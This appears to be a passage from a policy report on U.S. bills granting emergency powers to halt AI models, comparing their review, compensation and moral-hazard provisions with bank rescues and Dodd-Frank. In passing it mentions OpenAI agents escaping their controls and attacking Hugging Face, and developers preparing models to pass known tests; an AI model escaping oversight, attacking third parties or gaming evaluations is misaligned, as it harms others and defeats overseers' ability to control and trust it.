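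If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours, the law grants the petition automatically. The firm can appeal, but no court may pause the takeover during the appeal. If the judge rules against the Secretary, the judge must immediately give written reasons and let the Secretary correct and refile the petition. Anyone who recklessly reveals the proceedings can go to prison for up to five years, because news of the petition could start a run.

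A judge could probably check in a day whether a company is a financial company, but deciding whether it is close to default is much harder. Ball needed years with Lehman's records to estimate its net worth, and that estimate still had a range of $15 billion. In practice, a court working to this deadline can check whether the Secretary has a coherent case, which is useful, but it would rarely have time to discover that the figures were wrong.

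### Review periods in the AI bills

Of the two July bills, the Kill Switch Act lets a company go to court early but sets no end date for an order, while the FRONTIER Act limits how long an order can last but does not allow court review at first.

| Order | When a court can rule | If officials or the judge do nothing | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank takeover | Within 24 hours, before it starts | The takeover goes ahead | Three years, with two possible one-year extensions |
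| AI Kill Switch Act order | Once the company petitions, within 60 days of the order | The order continues | No limit |
| FRONTIER Act provisional order | Only after a final order | The order lapses | 45 days |
| FRONTIER Act final order | Once someone sues | The order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | 90 days, renewable any number of times |

Under the U.S. House text of the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an emergency order. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company must obey the order in the meantime. It can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not clearly require it to ask for reconsideration first.

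Suppose the Secretary shuts a model down on 1 March and the developer cooperates instead of suing. The deadline to sue passes on 30 April. In June the developer finishes a repair, but the Secretary refuses to restore the model. The bill contains no procedure for lifting an order and doesn't require the Secretary to lift one after the danger has passed. The developer could argue that the refusal was a new decision that a court should review, but it would be relying on general administrative law. A developer would therefore be wise to sue before the deadline even if it was willing to cooperate.

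The appeals court might also have little to examine. The bill does not require the order to state reasons, although the Secretary must send Congress a report on the determination behind it. That report has no deadline, and nothing requires the Secretary to publish it.

The FRONTIER Act is much more detailed. The U.S. House of Representatives text of 22 July requires every order to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. Before issuing a provisional order, the Commerce Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order at the hearing, according to the bill summary from the Office of Rep.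 Trahan (2026).

If Commerce had served its June 2026 order on Anthropic under this text, the timetable could have run like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce serves a provisional order and Anthropic requests a hearing |
| 12 July | Last day for the Secretary to decide |
| 19 July | The order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 29 July | If Anthropic sued on 19 July, the court must have set a schedule by now |
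| 17 October | A final order issued on 19 July lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| 15 January 2027 | A first renewal ends |

The hearing deadline gives the Secretary a reason to act promptly. If the developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary cannot issue a final order before deciding the case, and the provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. The Secretary cannot then issue another provisional order on the same facts. The developer can also ask at any time for an order to be lifted, and must get an answer within 14 days.

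Final orders have a weaker limit. Each renewal requires a new written finding based on current facts, but the bill does not cap the number of renewals. The court must handle the case as fast as possible but has no deadline for a ruling. A developer might still be waiting for judgment when the first renewal begins.

Four congressional committees would receive notice of each order within three days, another notice within seven days of its end, and a report on all orders at least twice a year. This schedule is much faster than the Kill Switch Act's, but the committees would have no special power to end an order.

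The revised FRONTIER Act may change these periods. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills before Congress in December. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have promised "strong government oversight and due process", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. The hearing rules need to take effect on the same day as the power to halt models. If they were delayed 18 months, like most of the bill's other measures, a developer could face an order with no settled way to contest it.

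### An 18-day order that no court could review

Under the July text, no court has jurisdiction to review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. A court can then consider both orders. If the Secretary never issues a final order, the developer cannot challenge the provisional one in court.

The June order lasted 18 days. Suppose it had been a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act and the Secretary had rejected Anthropic's arguments at a quick hearing on 23 June. If the Secretary had then done nothing, the order would have lapsed seven days later, on 30 June. Hundreds of millions of people would have lost access to a model, and no judge could have decided whether the order was lawful.

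The public might not learn the reasons either. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions where necessary, but does not have to publish a provisional order that lapses. An official who doubted that an order would survive in court would have two reasons to let it lapse. The official could still use the threat of another order to influence the developer, because a newly discovered jailbreak might count as different facts.

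The bill still allows one kind of immediate lawsuit, a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's "structure or authority" under the act, violates the Constitution. As in *Collins*, such a suit might produce an important ruling about government structure without helping the company. The bill's wording does not clearly cover a claim that the Secretary applied a valid law for an unconstitutional reason, such as punishing a company for its public statements. American courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress says so plainly, so a judge might hear that claim anyway, but the company could not count on it.

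A developer that disobeyed the provisional order so that it could get a ruling on it would risk prison. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court let the government prosecute sellers for breaking wartime price controls without letting them challenge the controls at trial. But Congress had created a separate court for such challenges. A developer whose provisional order had lapsed would have no such court, so the precedent only partially supports the FRONTIER Act's design.

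Deleting the ban on early review would not completely solve the problem. Federal courts generally dismiss a case as moot once there is nothing left to remedy, and a lapsed order leaves nothing to suspend. They make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to recur between the same parties. Commerce's warning in June that it might reimpose its controls would have helped Anthropic qualify. A claim for money more reliably keeps a case from becoming moot, because a court can still award money after the order ends. Congress could allow such a claim for a small fixed sum if it wanted courts to rule on legality without awarding large payments.

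Congress could require the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to review every emergency order, including those that have lapsed, just as it already requires GAO to review each use of the FDIC's systemic risk exception. Unlike a court, GAO could not award damages, but it could publish the evidence and determine whether the Secretary had treated other developers the same way.

### Secret evidence

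Officials will often learn of a danger from an intelligence agency, or have evidence that includes working instructions for an attack. They cannot put either kind of information in a public court file. But a developer that doesn't know what the evidence is cannot refute it or fix the fault.

American courts have required at least partial disclosure. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a naval training site in Oregon. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. In 2014 a federal appeals court left the decision alone but held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it.

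Secret evidence may also matter less than officials expect. In 2009 the British Treasury cut Iran's Bank Mellat off from the British financial system over alleged links to nuclear proliferation. In 2013 the Treasury persuaded Britain's Supreme Court to consider a secret judgment in the case at a hearing closed to the bank. The judges concluded that the hearing had made no difference, and ruled for the bank, partly because the Treasury had singled it out without good reason. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok to be sold or shut down, and it likewise did not use the classified evidence that the government had filed.

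In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied" before the hearing. The clause has no exception for classified material, although notices to Congress may have a classified annex. If an order relied on classified evidence, officials would have to disclose it, build the case on other evidence, or ignore the clause and hope a court excused them. Congress should settle this in advance, and could do so by letting a lawyer and an engineer with security clearances see the evidence on the developer's behalf and requiring an unclassified summary for everyone else. Large developers that work with the government already employ people with clearances, so they could find suitable people quickly.

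### Can judges assess a dangerous model?

Judges rarely have the training to test a language model, and American courts have recognised a similar problem in other technical fields. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about predictions of the effects of nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that a court "must generally be at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Estimates of what a jailbroken model might help a criminal do are at least as uncertain as those about nuclear waste.

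Many disputes about an order will be legal or procedural rather than technical. Whether access to a hosted model counts as an export, for example, is a question of law, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) federal judges have had to answer such questions without deferring to the agency's interpretation. Judges can also tell whether officials gave reasons, followed the required steps or ignored an obvious alternative.

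A court may be able to settle even the technical part with a test. The argument over Fable was largely about whether weaker models could find the same flaws. A court could appoint an independent expert to give the same software to several models and report the results. The Federal Rules of Evidence already allow judges to appoint experts, and a court that expected these cases could keep a list of people with the right skills and clearances. The expert would need access to the model and the details of the jailbreak, and the FRONTIER Act could guarantee that access.

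The harder task is deciding how much danger justifies taking a model offline. If an expert finds that a jailbreak raises an attacker's chance of success from 2 percent to 3 percent, the judge still has to decide whether that increase is enough to keep the model offline. That is a policy judgment, so it makes sense for the judge to defer more to elected officials and those who answer to them on this question than on the test results.

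### Paying for a mistaken order

Neither July bill provides compensation when an emergency order turns out to be mistaken. Companies would have to rely on general American law, which often protects the government.

In March 1989, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped imports of Chilean fruit after an anonymous threat and the discovery of cyanide in two grapes. Growers and importers sued for more than $200 million, arguing that the FDA's laboratory had made mistakes. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1995 without deciding whether the laboratory was right, because the law shields officials' policy choices from negligence claims.

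The Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but judges apply this unevenly to safety orders. Turkey farmers won compensation after a bird flu quarantine kept them from selling a healthy flock, while an egg producer lost a similar case over salmonella restrictions. An AI developer would have particular trouble, because such a claim normally assumes that the officials had authority to act, and the developer's main complaint may be that they had none.

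Officials might hesitate in a real emergency if the government had to pay for every mistake. If a shutdown cost a developer and its customers $50 million a day, an 18-day error would cost $900 million. An official might wait for better evidence to avoid that bill, even when a quick shutdown was the sensible choice. Taxpayers might also end up paying that much to one of the richest companies in the country.

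Without any compensation, though, the developer and its customers bear all the losses from an error they may not have caused. Britain's food law offers a compromise, under which an authority pays only if it fails to justify its notice in court. For AI, Congress could limit payment to orders that officials had no reasonable grounds to issue or kept in force after the grounds had disappeared. No payment would be due if an official stopped a model on a credible warning and released it after a reassuring test. Congress could also reserve part of any payment for customers, who had no control over the model's safeguards.

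The Bank Mellat case shows how expensive the alternative can be. After winning in 2013, the bank claimed more than £1 billion in damages from the British government, which settled in 2019, almost ten years after the original order.

### Orders aimed at political opponents

A government could use an emergency order to punish a developer for refusing a military contract, supporting the government's opponents or training a model to give answers the government disliked. Many observers suspected such a motive in June 2026. Even if the suspicion is false, it does damage because other companies may adjust their behaviour.

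The FRONTIER Act's requirements to give reasons and notify Congress would help, but one of its safeguards has a loophole. If the Secretary has published testing methods that bear on the danger, a final order must include a technical assessment that applies them. The Secretary therefore has more freedom if Commerce never publishes any. Congress could close the loophole by setting a deadline for publishing the methods and requiring the assessment to compare the model with similar ones from other companies. If a rival's model behaved the same way, the Secretary would have to order the same restriction or explain the difference.

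Another protection is to require approval from more than one agency. The FDIC's systemic risk exception requires this, and the extra approvals delayed officials by only a weekend in 2008. Section 8, by contrast, leaves the decision to the Commerce Secretary. Congress could let the Secretary issue a provisional order alone but require a second agency's approval for a final order. This would make it harder for an official to act on a personal grudge, but it would be a weaker protection than review by a judge because two officials appointed by the same president might share a political motive.

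Customers can also expose a pretext by suing. Two courts blocked the TikTok restrictions of August 2020, one after the company sued and the other after three people who made videos on the app did (Congressional Research Service, 2023). A developer that needs the government's goodwill may not sue, as Anthropic's choice in June suggests. The Kill Switch Act lets only the company petition the court. If Congress wants reliable review, it should also let affected customers bring a case.

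### Deference or early review

The argument for keeping judges out at first is strongest when a mistake would be permanent. If a court restores a model that can help people make a weapon, and someone uses it that night, a later ruling cannot undo the harm. Officials may also have information from several agencies that no judge could absorb in a day. They need to spend the first hours containing the danger instead of writing legal briefs. Anthropic's draft bill, which Hashim criticised, would take away that time by requiring officials to go to court first.

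Supporters of early review can argue that the person who issued an order is badly placed to judge it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would either hold the hearing on the Secretary's own order or choose the official who held it. Courts can also work quickly when they must. A judge blocked the first TikTok restrictions in September 2020, hours before they were due to take effect. The Supreme Court took up the case over the later TikTok law on 18 December 2024 and ruled on 17 January 2025.

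A court can review an order without suspending it, so both sides can have much of what they want. The reasons for deference mostly concern the danger of releasing a model too soon, so they do not justify making a judge wait 45 days to see the evidence. At $50 million a day, a mistaken order would cost $2.25 billion over 45 days, but $500 million if a court ended it after ten.

A workable rule might let the Secretary stop a model at once but require the government to bring the case to a named court within three days. If the government missed that deadline, the order would lapse. The judge would then have a week to decide whether there was enough evidence to keep the order in force until a full hearing. The model would stay offline until the judge decided, even if that took longer than a week, so a court delay alone would not put a dangerous model back online. Dodd-Frank's 24-hour limit would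 be too short, because an expert would hardly have time to run a test.

A judge might sometimes approve a bad order because the first evidence looked alarming, which is a reason to make the government prove its case again, to a higher standard, when it seeks a longer order. The government would also sometimes lose a case that it could have won with another month to prepare. That risk is harder to avoid, but officials could reduce it by running the most relevant tests before the hearing. In the June 2026 dispute, a hearing on 22 June would have given Commerce ten days to try Amazon's task on other companies' models and tell a judge what it found.

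## Do emergency powers encourage the risks they are meant to contain?

The rescues of 2008 probably encouraged some banks to take more risk, although economists disagree about how much. A power to switch off an AI model should have the opposite direct effect, because a shutdown order costs the developer money. The power could still encourage risk indirectly, for example by giving developers a reason to hide flaws. The evidence on these indirect effects in AI is mostly analogy, plus a few events from 2026.

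### Did saving Bear Stearns lead others to expect rescue?

The RealClearMarkets opinion article *The Bear Stearns Bailout Didn't Avert the Financial Crisis* (2018) blames the March 2008 rescue for the panic that September. Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five large Wall Street investment banks, and Lehman Brothers, the next smallest, was 50 percent larger. Investors could reasonably conclude that a government willing to save the smallest would save the others. Lenders who expect a rescue have little reason to examine a bank's assets or charge it more for taking risks.

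At least one investor said he had reasoned this way. Michael Luciano, a portfolio manager at the Reserve Primary Fund, had lent to Bear Stearns until two days before its near-collapse. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Crisis and Panic*, he later said he had assumed the government would save Lehman too. But he had a motive to blame the government for the fund's losses, and the fund had begun buying riskier company debt well before the Bear Stearns rescue.

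The timing makes the claim hard to prove. On the same weekend as the Bear Stearns rescue, the Fed created a programme to lend to securities dealers, and the New York Fed notes that Lehman was one of them. A lender who stayed with Lehman that spring might have expected a bailout, or might only have known that Lehman could now borrow from the Fed. Nobody knows what would have happened if Bear Stearns had gone bankrupt, and the same panic might have come six months earlier.

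Hett and Schmidt (2013), in *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations*, looked for signs of the expectation in market prices. A bailout usually protects a bank's lenders but not its shareholders. If investors expect one, bad news should still hurt the bank's shares but do less damage to its debt. The ratio of lenders' losses to shareholders' losses becomes

H × (1 − p)

where H is the normal ratio and p is the chance of a bailout. Suppose bad news that costs shareholders $1 normally costs lenders 20 cents. If investors see a 50 percent chance of a bailout, the lenders' loss falls to 10 cents.

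Before the crisis, this ratio varied with how risky each firm was. That link weakened at investment banks and other large financial firms after the Bear Stearns rescue, and almost disappeared after Lehman failed. It held at non-financial companies, so market turmoil does not explain the change. Investors evidently still expected rescues after Lehman failed, perhaps because the AIG loan and TARP followed so quickly. But Hett and Schmidt's method cannot separate the effect of the Bear Stearns rescue from that of the lending programme the Fed created the same weekend, and it measures what investors expected, not how banks behaved.

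*Bailouts And Moral Hazard*, which covers 781 banks in 90 countries, found that banks that seemed more likely to receive government support borrowed more and held riskier assets. So did banks whose competitors seemed more likely to receive it. Lehman's failure reduced the effect only briefly.

### Banks that won approval for TARP money

In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) could compare banks more closely because they knew which ones had applied for TARP money and failed to get it. Of the 521 publicly traded financial firms in their data, 416 had applied, the government had approved 329, and 278 had taken the money. Duchin and Sosyura compared how approved and rejected banks with similar finances changed after the decisions.

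The approved banks did not lend noticeably more than the rejected ones, but they made riskier loans. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with the rejected banks. The data included mortgage applications that banks had turned down, so the researchers could check that the approved banks were not simply receiving riskier applications. The approved banks also bought riskier securities. Their ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6 percent relative to the rejected banks, which should have made them safer, but their risk of default rose by 21.4 percent.

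Approval for government capital seems in itself to have led banks to take more risk, perhaps because they and their lenders took it as a sign that the government would help again. Fifty-one banks won approval but declined the money, and approved banks that did not receive it took on about as much extra risk as those that did. This does not fit well with two other explanations, that officials pressed the banks to lend to weaker borrowers or that the banks used their new capital to buy bargains. The riskier assets also led to larger losses later, so they were not bargains.

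The Treasury may also have approved banks that were about to become riskier anyway. To test this, Duchin and Sosyura used banks' local connections to members of the House finance committees, which could help a bank win approval but should not otherwise have changed its lending. The results were similar, but they would be less convincing if well-connected banks already expected favours, and they cover only about the first two years after approval.

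### German savings banks lose their guarantee

During a crisis it is hard to separate the effects of a guarantee from those of the panic. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010) therefore studied a guarantee that ended in calmer times, in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*. Germany's savings banks belong to local governments and lend mostly to households and small firms. Until 2001 the government guaranteed their debts. Private banks complained of unfair competition, and a European lawsuit led to a decision in July 2001 to phase out the guarantee by 2005.

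The study uses data linking savings banks to their business borrowers from 1996 to 2006. After the decision, the banks dropped their riskiest borrowers and became stricter with new ones. The average borrower's Z-score, a measure of financial health, rose by 7.5 percent. The average loan shrank by 17.2 percent, and the remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more interest even though they were safer. Savings banks that were riskier beforehand changed the most. German banks that never had the guarantee showed no such changes.

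*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* reaches the opposite conclusion about the same kind of bank. It reports that losing the guarantee raised the savings banks' borrowing costs and lowered their value, and that they responded by taking more risk. Economic theory allows for both results. A guarantee makes lenders monitor a bank less closely, but it also increases the bank's future profits, so the bank has more to lose by taking risks. Gropp and colleagues are more persuasive on business lending because they have evidence from individual borrowers, but removing a guarantee may not make every bank safer.

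### What large banks saved on borrowing

If lenders expect the government to save a large bank, they should accept a lower interest rate from it. GAO's *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) tried to measure this advantage by comparing bonds issued by banks with $1 trillion in assets with bonds issued by similarly risky banks with $10 billion. There are several reasonable ways to measure size and risk, so GAO ran 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013.

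| Year | Interest cost of the larger banks, compared with the smaller ones | Models in which the larger banks paid less |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.17 to 6.30 percentage points lower | 42 of 42 |
| 2009 | 0.30 to 6.28 percentage points lower | 42 of 42 |
| 2013 | From 1.96 percentage points lower to 0.63 higher | 12 of 42 |

The advantage could return if banks became riskier. When GAO assumed that banks were as risky in 2013 as in 2008, most models again showed larger banks paying less to borrow. Lenders have little reason to value a rescue when failure seems unlikely. But at that same level of risk, fewer models showed an advantage for 2013 than for 2008, so expectations of rescue had probably fallen. GAO could not fully separate those expectations from other reasons why large banks borrow cheaply, and its estimates vary too widely to establish the size of the subsidy.

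### Penalties, losses and advance charges

Governments can reduce moral hazard by making help expensive. Central bankers often cite advice, attributed to the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot, to lend freely in a panic to solvent banks, against good collateral and at a penalty rate. The AIG loan was so expensive that a major shareholder sued. But Judge's *Guarantor of Last Resort* points out that in 2008 the Fed often charged attractive rates and accepted collateral of uncertain value. Judge thinks strict terms would not have stopped the panic. A high price may also lead firms to delay asking for help.

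Officials can also save a bank's business while its owners and some lenders take losses. Dodd-Frank's power to wind up large firms is meant to allow this, and it may have changed expectations of government support even though it has never been used. In November 2013 the rating agency Moody's stopped assuming that the government would support eight of the largest American bank holding companies. According to GAO, Moody's cited the FDIC's progress in preparing to use the power.

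Fees and capital rules apply before a crisis. A fee that matched each bank's risk exactly would remove the incentive to gamble, but regulators cannot measure risk that precisely. Duchin and Sosyura cite a 1986 model in which banks behave safely while examiners are assessing them and take more risk between examinations. The TARP banks in their study looked safer by the official capital ratios even though they had replaced safe loans and securities with riskier ones of the same general type. The Group of Thirty still regards stricter capital rules as substantial progress. It also treats avoiding moral hazard as only one aim of crisis policy, along with limiting the economic damage, the public cost and the loss of political legitimacy.

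### Why a stop order reverses the argument

A rescue protects a firm from losses caused by its own risk-taking, whereas a stop order adds to those losses. Suppose a model earns $30 million a day and an order takes it offline for 18 days, as one did in June 2026. The developer would lose $540 million. Extra testing that cut the chance of such a shutdown from 10 percent to 5 percent would be worth $27 million to the developer, not counting any harm it prevented.

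In a rough parallel to TARP, German authorities forced new capital on the weakest 7 percent of banks, according to research that Duchin and Sosyura describe. TARP approval suggested that a bank was healthy or important, but the German intervention marked a bank as troubled, and the banks generally took less risk afterwards.

The incentive weakens if companies cannot tell what would lead to an order. After June, other developers had no published standard for judging whether better safeguards would have kept Fable online. A developer can also avoid an order by keeping officials from finding a danger, which may be cheaper than removing it.

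### Leaving safety to the government's switch

A developer might spend less on its own monitoring if it expects officials to catch and stop a dangerous model. It would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, so it might accept more risk than the public would. This argument rests entirely on an analogy with banks and their lenders. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 cannot be used to test it, because the company's controls failed at a time when officials had no clear power to switch off its systems.

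The TARP study suggests that official approval may encourage more risk-taking than emergency powers do. Banks took more risk once the government had approved them, whether or not they received money. A developer might similarly relax its own checks after its model passes a government review. Licensing under the MONITOR Act would create that risk, and the voluntary testing framework already does to a lesser extent. A developer might also prepare an AI model to pass a known test, as the banks in the 1986 model prepared for their examiners.

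Congress could reduce the temptation by stating that neither official approval nor the absence of an order is a defence when a model causes harm. The AI Kill Switch Act's requirement that companies keep a working shutdown system would also help, because they could not then leave shutdowns to officials. Congress could also require a company whose controls failed to pay for the government's emergency response, much as banks pay for deposit insurance.

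### Hiding flaws to avoid a shutdown

A company that reports a serious flaw may lose its product, while a company that keeps quiet may get away with it. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

r < d × (h + F)

where r is the expected cost of reporting, d is the chance that officials discover a hidden flaw, h is the cost of the shutdown that would follow, and F is the fine for hiding it.

Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $500 million whether it reports a flaw or officials discover it, and officials have a 20 percent chance of discovering a flaw the company hides. The fine for hiding it would have to exceed $2 billion to make reporting cheaper. California's S.B. 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. But if a company that reports promptly can fix the flaw or disable one function before any shutdown, and this cuts its expected cost to $50 million, reporting is cheaper even with no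 fine, because hiding the flaw has an expected cost of $100 million.

Maldonado warns that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if the government responds with recalls. Companies have continued to disclose some incidents since June. OpenAI published a detailed account of its agents' attack in August, and Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip in October. But Hugging Face was already investigating the attack when OpenAI contacted it, so OpenAI could not have counted on secrecy. These examples are also weak evidence of how common concealment is, because the public has no way to know about flaws that companies have kept hidden.

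Maldonado proposes that Congress protect confidential reports of severe flaws from unnecessary release and allow only authorised officials to see them. American aviation has had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident.

An AI law could likewise waive fines when a company promptly reports a problem, and give the company a set time to fix it. The law should not promise that officials will never act on what they learn, because a company could then protect a dangerous model from shutdown by reporting it. Officials would need to keep the power to stop a model at once if leaving it running during the repair would be too dangerous.

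### Models too embedded to switch off

An AI model could become too big to fail, as some banks did. If hospitals, banks and government departments all depend on one model, officials may be reluctant to order its withdrawal. A developer that knows this has less reason to fear such an order. It also has a reason to sign up critical customers quickly and make it hard for them to leave. Customers might prefer the most widely used model because officials seem least likely to turn it off.

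The June shutdown is weak evidence against this. Commerce withdrew Fable even though hospitals were using it, but the model had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models remained available. Officials might hesitate much longer over a model that hospitals had used for three years. Buyers may reduce the problem by dividing their work among suppliers, as Maldonado expects. The claim that developers will exploit their customers' dependence still rests on an analogy with banks.

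Besides protecting patients, required fallback systems would make the threat of an order more believable. The Dodd-Frank Act offers a precedent by requiring large banks to write "living wills", which are plans for their own orderly failure. A developer with many critical customers could similarly be required to list the services that depend on each model, the replacement each service would use and how long the switch would take. Some investors told GAO that they doubted living wills would be effective, and one complained that the public could see too little of them. Regulators could address both concerns by running practice switches and publishing the results.

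Congress could also increase a developer's duties as the number of critical services that depend on it grows. Gropp and colleagues support a similar idea for the largest banks, which would have to hold extra capital to offset the effect of expected guarantees.

### Reports from rivals

A stop order sends the developer's customers to its competitors, which gives those competitors a reason to report the developer's flaws and perhaps exaggerate them. Some support for this comes from German research described by Duchin and Sosyura, which found that disciplinary action against one bank gave other banks a competitive advantage.

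The nearest AI example is Amazon's warning to the government about the Fable jailbreak, but it does not show that a rival used an emergency power to win customers. Amazon's motives are uncertain because it develops its own AI models but was also Anthropic's investor and cloud host (Tech Times, *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown*, 2026) and stood to lose from the shutdown.

Officials should consider reports from competitors, who have the skill and the computers to find flaws that others miss. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by agreement and published what they found. If such reports were banned, officials would lose useful warnings.

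A better rule would require anyone who reports a flaw to declare their financial interests. An independent tester would then have to reproduce the flaw before officials issued an order, unless the danger was immediate. The tester could run the same attack on other companies' models, including the reporter's own. A company would be less likely to exaggerate a flaw if its own model might share it. Maldonado would go further and bar officials from restricting a closed American model without proof that open-weight and foreign systems lack the same capability. That would prevent some pointless orders, but gathering the proof could take too long on the first day of an emergency.

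### Emergency orders in place of ordinary rules

Having an emergency power can also make officials careless. An ordinary rule takes months of consultation and must usually apply to every company in the same position, whereas officials can issue an emergency order in an afternoon and apply it to a single company. They may therefore put off writing rules, or use an order to obtain promises they might not have obtained through the normal process.

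The evidence from 2026 bears more directly on this danger than on the others. Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic only after the company made promises that covered future models. Maldonado calls the outcome "a negotiated settlement conducted through private letters" and notes that it produced no published standard. Five months later, other developers still had no general rule on how serious a jailbreak must be before the government intervenes.

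On the other hand, using emergency powers can prompt legislators to write ordinary rules. The bank rescues led to Dodd-Frank within two years, and members of Congress cited the June order as one reason for proposing the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It is too early to know whether the AI orders will delay or hasten ordinary rules.

Judge's proposed limits on emergency guarantees address a similar problem in banking, where officials may avoid dealing with the cause of a panic once a guarantee has calmed it. An AI statute could require a review within 90 days after every order ends. The agency would have to publish what went wrong and whether an ordinary rule could have prevented it, and either propose that rule or explain why none was needed.

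A complete ban on repeat orders would be dangerous because a second model might develop the same fault before the rule was ready. Congress could instead limit a repeat order to ten days unless another agency agreed to extend it. It could also require that every condition for lifting an order relate to the danger that prompted it. Officials who wanted promises about a company's future models would then have to propose a rule and let the rest of the industry comment on it.
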